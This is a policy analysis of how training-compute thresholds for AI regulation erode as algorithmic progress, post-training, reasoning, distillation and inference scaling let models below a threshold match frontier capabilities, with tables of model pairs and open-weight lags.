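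The catalogue lists the transformer experiment at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, run on a single machine with eight chips. So the invention with the largest scale-dependent gain came from a small experiment, and the largest training budgets later benefited most from it.

Barnett's count gives a minor tweak the same weight as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, later work to check that a method still works at scale, and unpublished work at closed companies. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used to develop them grew 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median would be 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

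Josephson, who worked on the Sanderson study, thinks in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that large companies keep an advantage because their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to find good methods that look useless on eight. Automated research could reduce that advantage. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on one track of the speedrun and beat the human record of 2,990 training steps with 2,930. Their roughly 10,000 runs together used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and no single run came near a compute threshold.

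### What this means for a threshold

The table converts Gundlach and colleagues' components into half-lives for different capabilities. It leaves out the switch to transformers, which cannot happen again, and spreads the remaining gains (the Chinchilla correction and the 2.6× that applies at every scale) over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

| Compute needed with 2017 methods (FLOP) | Compute needed with 2023 methods (FLOP) | Average yearly fall | Half-life |
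|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 4 × 10^18 | 1.2× | 52 months |
| 10^23 | 5 × 10^21 | 1.6× | 17 months |
| 10^25 | 8 × 10^22 | 2.2× | 10 months |

Nobody trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2017, so the bottom row is hypothetical. All the rates are too low for finished models because they leave out gains from data and post-training. But it would matter to a regulator that the compute needed for a capability falls quickly when the requirement is very large, and more slowly as it shrinks.

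Suppose, for illustration, that a capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP, and that r is 10 until the requirement reaches 10^25 and 3 after that. The requirement falls below a threshold of 10^25 after 12 months, as it would at a constant 10× a year. It reaches 10^24 after 37 months instead of 24, and 10^23 after 62 months instead of 36. If r does fall like this, the constant-rate formula is accurate for a threshold just below the frontier but greatly underestimates how long a low one lasts.

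The data on finished models do not show this slowdown. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, efficiency improved most slowly in the two highest capability bands, the reverse of what would be expected from Gundlach and colleagues' results. The estimates for those bands rest on few models, but they include gains from better data and from learning from stronger models, both of which may help small developers most. For now, the evidence for a long half-life at 10^23 FLOP is good for pretraining loss but weak for what finished models can do.

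It also matters whether compute keeps growing. A reporting threshold lets companies keep scaling up and finding methods that work only at large scale. Forethought adds that these methods become easier to spot as compute budgets grow, because even a crude version beats the old method by a wide margin. A ban on training above some limit, such as the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP, would stop compute budgets from growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress would then slow substantially. Forethought concludes that such a limit would hold up better than the treaty's assumption of 3× algorithmic progress a year implies, and that the treaty's restrictions on research would be less necessary.

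Forethought is cautious about relying on this. If past progress depended on growing budgets, it is a poor guide to progress once budgets stop growing. The methods available at today's scale might run out quickly, or there might be many that nobody looked for while scaling up was easier. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to turn to methods that are cheap to develop and suit smaller models, and those methods would weaken the cap.

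## How much can post-training and inference add below a training threshold?

The experiments on small and large budgets leave out post-training, distillation and longer reasoning. None of these needs a larger pretraining run, so a developer below a threshold can use them all.

### Fine-tuning before reasoning models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates the compute-equivalent gains of many post-training methods. It uses published scores and no new experiments, so many of its figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is at least 20×.

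The methods below make each answer no more expensive.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: using tools | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% |
| WebGPT: using a web browser | Over 13× on answering factual questions | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5× on science, over 67× on mathematics | 10% |
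| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% |

Most of the methods in the review gave gains of more than 5×, and some more than 20×, but the gains are often narrow. A model that has only learned to predict text is bad at following instructions however large it is, which explains why InstructGPT's gain is enormous for following instructions but absent on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues also could not tell how gains from several methods combine or how they change with model size, so multiplying the rows of the table would give a meaningless number.

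### Reasoning training

Reasoning models brought a broader gain. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its size by comparing OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute.

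They repeated this with two mathematics tests and other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. A 10× gain would take a little over two years at the pretraining rate that Ho and colleagues found, 2.7× a year. OpenAI probably achieved it with less than 20% more training compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, so Ho and Berg could estimate how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from the longer reasoning. Each contributed roughly 3×, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

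These figures are partly guesswork, because Ho and Berg had to assume which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Their curve also ignores improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain look too small. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed almost no improvement. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, but a lot with competition mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward the right ones. Epoch AI has since warned that the general speed-up in capability scores may also be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The 10× figure is therefore fair for mathematics and science but too high for some other abilities.

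### How large have reinforcement learning runs become?

Reasoning training took little compute at first because companies had barely scaled it up. OpenAI reported in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that more compute improves reinforcement learning in the same way as pretraining, and that it had used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. If o3's reasoning training took less than 20% as much compute as pretraining, as Ho and Berg thought likely, o1's took less than 2%. Another tenfold increase after o3 could bring reasoning training to up to twice the pretraining compute.

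Early increases in reinforcement learning add little to a model's total FLOP, but later ones add enough that a developer just below a threshold would eventually have to choose between more pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Some companies have already shifted the balance toward post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on scaling post-training with a smaller model.

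Figures for 2026 are scarce. In February, Epoch AI's review of algorithmic progress found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Faisal reports that Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes post-training. So if reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pretraining, each stage of those runs used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

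### More capability at the same pretraining loss

OpenAI's published losses give another way to isolate the gains from post-training and inference. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The intermediate model, o1, scores 142.5. On Epoch AI's version of the index, o3 scores 147, so the result does not depend much on who did the scoring.

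GPT-4.5 helps to convert the gap into compute. This much larger model has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137, 10 points above GPT-4o. If it took five to ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, and every 10 points takes the same multiple, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to 35× to 160× as much pretraining compute.

This is well above the 10× from Ho and Berg, and it is probably too high for post-training alone. o3 uses much more compute on each answer, and OpenAI may have built it on the later GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 also never had reasoning training, and ECI relies heavily on tests where such training helps most. The comparison still shows that a model can overtake a much larger one without better pretraining.

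Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to about 140 in under a year.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) measures how fast finished models keep improving at a fixed pretraining loss. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the underlying pretrained model's loss on recent text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A linear equation that predicts the finished model's ECI score from this loss and the release date explains 90% of the variation in scores.

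At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Gains from post-training and longer reasoning were therefore about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). A developer that never improved its pretraining would need almost two years to match one year of those models' gains. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

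For a FLOP threshold, these 6.9 points add to the gains from better pretraining, because developers also need less compute each year to reach any given loss. Part of the improvement may come from stronger closed models, since some open-weight developers train on their outputs. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed companies, or to a world with a limit on pretraining loss, where every company would focus on post-training.

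Researchers disagree about how long such gains can last. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes techniques other than pretraining as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. On that view, gains from post-training should run out unless pretraining improves too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov's data fit either view, because they cover only 18 months, which is too short to show a ceiling.

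### Distillation and synthetic data

DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, took only about 3% as much compute to train as BERT did. But BERT had to be trained first, so if a regulator counted the compute for both models, DistilBERT's total would be about 103% of BERT's.

Savings can pass from one generation to the next when other models write part of the pretraining data. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then built the final R1 on V3. So some of the gains from reinforcement learning in one generation went into the next generation's pretraining, where no estimate of post-training compute would include them.

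### The exchange rate between training and inference

A model can also do better if it uses more compute to reason for longer on each answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were writing rules around pretraining scale just as companies turned to longer reasoning. Caputo also saw signs that progress from pretraining was stalling. That view has held up poorly, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but longer reasoning is still a separate way to make models more capable.

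The exchange rate is the compute-equivalent gain from a given increase in inference compute. The first three rows below use Davidson and colleagues' figures, which are lower bounds, and the last uses Ho and Berg's.

| Method | Inference compute per answer | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain for each tenfold increase in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | 10× | Over 9× | 9× |
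| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | 200× | Over 26× | 4× |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible programs | 80× | Over 10× | 3× |
| Extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–20× | About 3× | 2.4–3× |

The last column is the gain raised to the power (1 ÷ the number of tenfold increases). The results come from different models and tests, so the column is only a rough guide. But in every row, increasing inference compute by a given factor is equivalent to increasing training compute by a smaller factor.

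*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, without measuring it, that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. That hundredfold saving would take about 125 times more inference if each tenfold increase in inference can replace a 9× increase in training compute, and about 16,000 times more if it can replace only a 3× increase.

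Even these figures assume that the rate stays constant, and it doesn't. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred. Further attempts add almost nothing. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred attempts raise the chance to about 1%. Extra inference therefore helps most on problems the model already solves occasionally and whose answers can be checked. Without a reliable check, the gains level off sooner.

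Actual scores also flatten as models use more compute per answer. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test, as reporting that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times more compute. The extra compute roughly halved the error rate, but that is a small gain for such a large increase. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute on each answer, scores 147.5 against o3's 147.1, and GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3 against GPT-5's 150.0. When a model already reasons at length, more reasoning adds little to its average score, though it may help a lot on a few hard problems.

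### Who pays for inference, and does the cost limit misuse?

Training uses compute once, while inference uses it for every answer. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. If the reasoning lets the developer train with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the 9 × 10^25 FLOP saved is enough for the reasoning in 45 billion answers, or 150 for each of 300 million users.

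A company with that many users may find it cheaper to train a better model, but someone who needs a thousand answers will not. Those answers take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which an Nvidia A100 at top speed performs in under two hours.

Falling prices weaken the barrier further. Gundlach estimates that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls by about 3.22× a year, excluding the effect of cheaper chips. A critic in the comments under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the fall at perhaps 16× to 26× a year. If a method needs 172 times more inference than a user can afford today, it becomes affordable in about four and a half years at the first rate and in 19 to 22 months at the others. Part of the fall comes from smaller models replacing larger ones, so a user may have to switch models to benefit, but a regulator who looked only at training compute would still miss the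 change.

One argument that inference costs will limit misuse is that many harmful uses need a great many answers. An automated attack on thousands of computer networks would need sustained access to a lot of hardware, which the attacker would probably rent. Ansari notes that companies that rent out chips or run models for customers could check their customers' identities and keep records. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models during inference, Ansari judges that 15 need only technology already in commercial use.

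The objection is that some harms need only a few good answers. Davidson and colleagues note that for someone who wants to demonstrate a capability once, the one-time training cost matters more because a single use needs little inference. Ansari's mechanisms also depend on a cooperative company running the model. None is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities, and a user who can fine-tune the model can remove its built-in safeguards. Most of the scheme doesn't cover models that run on private hardware.

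Inference costs therefore limit the scale of misuse more than they prevent it. They protect best against operations that need millions of answers, and this protection weakens each year as prices fall.

### A model at half the threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold of 10^25, and then gets a 10× gain from post-training and longer reasoning. The model's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so on tests where the gain applies, it matches a plain pretrained model trained with five times the threshold compute. With extended reasoning turned off, a gain of about 3× would put effective compute at roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold.

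Whether the rule applies depends on what compute the regulator counts in addition to pretraining. Suppose post-training took 20% as much compute as pretraining, and a teacher model wrote a trillion tokens of training text. Suppose the teacher was trained with 10^26 FLOP and has 200 billion active parameters. Generating the text would then take 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the regulator counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
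|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and post-training | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 6.4 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |

Only the last rule puts the model over the threshold, and it would do the same to almost any model, however small, that learned from a frontier model. With heavier reinforcement learning, an earlier rule would also put the model over. If post-training took as much compute as pretraining, the two would total exactly 10^25, and running the teacher would push the total over.

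More generally, if post-training takes a fraction p of the pretraining compute and the total gain is G, the highest effective compute available below a threshold T is

G × T ÷ (1 + p)

Suppose post-training improves a model as much as 10 times more pretraining compute would, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts both pretraining and post-training. A developer at the threshold could then match a model pretrained with 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP if post-training uses 20% as much compute as pretraining, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP if it uses the same amount. Counting post-training compute reduces the gain, but the developer still gets far more capability than pretraining alone would give under the same threshold.

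The 10× gain reduces coverage only to the extent that it arrived after lawmakers set the threshold. If the models they had in mind already had the same gain, the threshold already accounts for it. The European Union settled on 10^25 FLOP before o1 existed, so its threshold does not account for the gain from reasoning. On mathematics and science, reasoning alone would have used up Heim and Koessler's tenfold buffer.

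Counting only pretraining also gives developers a reason to move work out of pretraining. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about Kaplan's post, Kaplan expects that companies facing a pretraining limit might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. If the rule left out post-training, most of such a company's training could then go uncounted.

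## How soon are frontier models matched by models trained with far less compute?

When a new model matches an older one that took ten times as much compute, the gap includes any gains from better pretraining, post-training and longer reasoning. Pairs like this are easier to check than a trend line through dozens of models. But a pair can overstate efficiency gains if the older model's developer wasted compute, or if the newer model learned from a stronger one (distillation) or was tuned to popular tests.

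### Nine pairs

Epoch AI lists release dates, capability scores (ECI) and, where it can, estimates of training compute. The table uses its figures, except for the compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher calculated.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Gemma 3 27B (12 March 2025) | 24 | 2.1 × 10^25 → 2.3 × 10^24 | 9× | 126.0 → 131.1 |
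| Claude 2 (11 July 2023) | Gemma 2 9B (24 June 2024) | 11.5 | 3.9 × 10^24 → 4.3 × 10^23 | 9× | 119.5 → 119.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (26 December 2024) | 6.2 | 2.7 × 10^25 → 3.3 × 10^24 | 8× | 130.0 → 133.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (19 September 2024) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (29 April 2025) | 7.3 | 7.8 × 10^24 → 7.8 × 10^23 | 10× | 129.4 → ahead on Scher's tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (28 May 2025) | 3.1 | 3.3 × 10^25 → 4.0 × 10^24 | 8× | 142.0 → 142.2 |
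| GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) | DeepSeek-V3, updated (24 March 2025) | 0.8 | 3.8 × 10^26 → 3.3 × 10^24 | 115× | 137.7 → 137.2 |
| Grok 4 (9 July 2025) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 1.0 | 5.0 × 10^26 → 6.6 × 10^25 | 8× | 147.4 → 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (9 July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 6.6 | 5.0 × 10^26 → 5.8 × 10^24 | 86× | 147.4 → 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 5.7 | 6.6 × 10^25 → 5.8 × 10^24 | 11× | 150.0 → 148.2 |

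Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The uncertainty range around each ECI score is roughly 6 to 12 points wide, so a difference of one or two points doesn't show which model is better.

### Expensive first models

Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out 29 days later, and a month of improvement in methods can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, three months before Grok 4 scored 147.4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives o3 and Grok 4 the same capability, 2.51, and gives GPT-5 2.65. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5's lead equals about three months of normal progress, and it came out not quite four months after o3. Most of the eightfold gap therefore comes from xAI's heavy use of compute, some of it for post-training,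 rather than from better methods.

OpenAI may also have used outputs from GPT-4.5, the largest model in its GPT series, to train GPT-5. If so, a developer without such a model could not have copied the whole compute saving.

The gap between GPT-4.5 and the updated DeepSeek-V3 is even less useful for measuring progress. Extrapolated, it implies that the compute needed to match a model falls by about 10^30× a year. GPT-4.5 never had the reasoning training that raises scores on many of ECI's tests, and OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini had scored 136.7 five months earlier. Such gains can take little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 133.1 for the December version to 137.2 for the March version, yet Epoch AI gives both the same training compute.

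### Pairs that show better methods

The two Qwen models give the cleanest comparison, because Alibaba trained both and both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. Scher found that the two were very close in ability before post-training. Alibaba therefore cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten for about the same ability, and reasoning training then put the newer model well ahead. The newer model isn't cheaper to use, though, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens per answer. Qwen3 was probably also tuned to tests somewhat, given its synthetic training data.

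Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have wasted compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took slightly more compute than GPT-4 and scored four points higher. DeepSeek matched both Sonnet models within months, using about an eighth of the compute. Distillation probably helped, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much its models learned from rivals' models. The three-month gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated DeepSeek-R1 also understates the lag, because OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.8 in December 2024. Counting from o1, DeepSeek took a little over five months.

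Google's two Gemma models took much longer to catch up. Gemma 3 27B scored five points higher than GPT-4, so its 24-month gap probably overstates the time needed to match GPT-4. Gemma 2 27B came within 3.5 points of GPT-4's score after 15 months, using exactly a tenth of the compute. Google already had stronger models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the Gemma models may also have been distilled.

The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also points to slower progress. The two models took about the same compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on the MMLU exam. From this, Epoch AI derived a yearly fall in compute (r) of 2× to 5×, or between 32× and about 3,100× over the five years between the models. At those rates a tenfold fall takes 17 to 40 months, far longer than in most of the other pairs.

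MMLU may be part of the reason. The best models already score close to the highest achievable mark on it, so it can't measure all of the improvement. On the other hand, its questions have been public for years, which favours newer models. OpenAI also had far stronger models than gpt-oss-20b by 2025 and could have used their outputs to train it.

### Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 86 times less training compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because it took far less compute to train than Grok 4 or GPT-4.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 1.8 points of it, with about an eleventh of the compute. The best ECI scores rise by about 14 points a year, so 1.8 points is about six weeks of progress.

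Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026, passing GPT-5 after a little more than eight months. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for it.

Training GPT-5 took 6.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and training Kimi K2.5 took less than the threshold. If Kimi K2.6 also stayed below it, a model under the threshold matched GPT-5 on this capability between six and eight months after GPT-5's release. Release dates and FLOP estimates can't show how much of that speed came from distillation or tuning to the tests.

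### A short lag does not mean less compute

News reports often give the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models in months. This gap is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one continuous scale over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. Closed companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased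 models.

A model's lag is a poor guide to its training compute, as two of Raschka's older examples show. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. The EU's threshold would have covered Llama but not DeepSeek-R1.

A developer can keep up with the frontier just by using more compute. The largest training runs grow about 5× a year. If a company uses the same methods and compute that the leader used four months ago, it stays four months behind, and the leader's current training run uses only 1.7 times as much compute.

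Amazon Ergo could be an example. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active for any one token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its pretraining would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from 2025, implies that it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. If Amazon used as many, Ergo is slightly above the threshold.

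### How long is the open-weight lag?

On general tests, the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models has been fairly stable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of software tasks, because the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times longer than the best open ones and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

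Lags are also longer on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they have never seen, so tuning to public tests may account for about four months of apparent progress.

A recent change to the Intelligence Index supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. The new version also includes harder coding and science tasks, which could spread scores further apart even if no developer had tuned its models to public tests.

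Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind frontier models and calls the stability of that lag remarkable, given that open developers have far smaller budgets. If that is right, open developers must have been getting more out of their compute, because spending alone could not have kept them so close.

### Models that run on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single top-end gaming card, which costs under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, an updated Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in practice, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks.

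The result also depends on the test. Gemma 3 27B scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30. But on LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, Gemma scored 1,363 and GPT-4o scored 1,343.

Some of these models also run on a laptop. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis timed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, and it finished a set of agent tasks in 18.7 minutes.

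A model that runs on modest hardware did not necessarily take little compute to train. Training Gemma 3 27B took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and needs far more memory. Developers have also been training small models on more text. According to Epoch AI's page on open-weight models, training data per active parameter has grown 3.1× a year since 2022. The consumer-hardware lag therefore shows how soon many people can use a capability, but the coverage of a training-compute threshold depends on how soon someone can train a model with that capability using far less compute.

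### What happened to the forecasts for September 2026?

In December 2025, Scher and the critic in the comments forecast how little training compute a model would need to score 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Forecaster | Least compute on 29 September 2026 (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall over the year |
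|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |

The index was less predictable over the year than the critic assumed. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.0, on which the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the old version, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis says it had moved all its published scores to version 4.1.1 by 6 August. On 4 September, less than four weeks before the forecasts fell due, it dropped the GPQA Diamond science questions because models had largely mastered them, and added harder tests of office work and long documents.

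A score of 65 in September 2026 required far more ability than it had a year earlier. The forecasts are therefore void as worded, and settling them properly would require running the 2025 tests on the small models of 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used instead, because Epoch AI did not reset its scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, so it is about the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but if Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

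That would be a fivefold reduction in compute in five months, with seven months still to go. It is ahead of the pace of both forecasts, since Scher's rate implies 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for that date and the critic's implies 1.3 × 10^24, and it falls within both intervals. Developers would have had to cut the requirement by another factor of 4 to reach Scher's central forecast by September, or by another factor of 2.6 to reach the critic's.

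The guess about how much text the model was trained on could easily be wrong. With twice as much text, training would have taken 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still inside Scher's interval but outside the critic's. The evidence counts more strongly against a rate of 3× a year. At that rate, the requirement would have been 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in September, and Qwen 3.5 Flash was probably below that in February. If reasoning training used a negligible amount of compute, Alibaba would have had to train the model on over 70 trillion tokens to exceed that figure.

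### The lag to a tenfold reduction

The pairs have different ratios, so comparing them requires converting each to the time for exactly a tenfold fall:

months to a tenfold fall = months apart × ln 10 ÷ ln(ratio)

The table leaves out pairs that start with Grok 4 or GPT-4.5 because those models used a lot of compute relative to their scores. It measures the updated DeepSeek-R1's lag from the release of o1.

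| Pair | Months to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to DeepSeek-R1, updated | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to Qwen 3.5 Flash (compute assumed) | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.3 |
| Claude 2 to Gemma 2 9B | 12 |
| GPT-4 to Gemma 3 27B | 25 |

The median time to catch up across the seven pairs is about seven months, which corresponds to an r of about 50× a year. The five pairs whose first model came out in 2024 or later all took close to that long, and the two earlier pairs took much longer. Catching up may have become faster since 2023, as developers gained reasoning training and stronger models to learn from, but seven pairs are too few to be sure.

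Seven months is probably too short an estimate, because capabilities that no low-compute model has matched get less attention than those that one has. Tuning to public tests also shortens the measured lag. If using private tests adds about four months, as it does to the open-weight lag, a tenfold fall in compute takes about 11 months, and r is about 12×. This correction is rough because it comes from comparing open and closed models of any size. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute that a capability first needed would then cover it for about seven to 11 months.

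## Do hazardous capabilities become cheaper as fast as general benchmark scores?

The estimate of seven to 11 months comes from general benchmark scores, but lawmakers set thresholds largely because of particular dangers, such as models that help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Almost no studies measure how the training compute needed for a hazardous capability changes over time. Researchers have instead measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models on tests of dangerous skills, several times for hacking but hardly at all for biology.

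### Why the rates could differ

Most general benchmarks consist of separate questions, whereas a cyberattack is a chain of steps, and one failed step can end it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model can't retry, and its chance of success is the same at each step. At 90% per step, it completes 3% of attacks. At 95% it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. A cheap model that is slightly less reliable than an expensive one can therefore be much less dangerous, and a small later improvement can suddenly make it dangerous.

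Hacking and laboratory biology also differ in their training data. Public code and descriptions of old security flaws are plentiful, and a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve hacking skill. Laboratory biology is harder to learn this way, because scientists pass on much of the practical skill in person and experiments take days to give a result. The compute needed to reach a given level of hacking skill should therefore fall at about the same rate as for programming, while the compute needed for practical biology should fall more slowly.

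Developers can also remove dangerous text from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training leaves the skill in the model's parameters, so it hardly affects how much compute a model needs to learn the skill.

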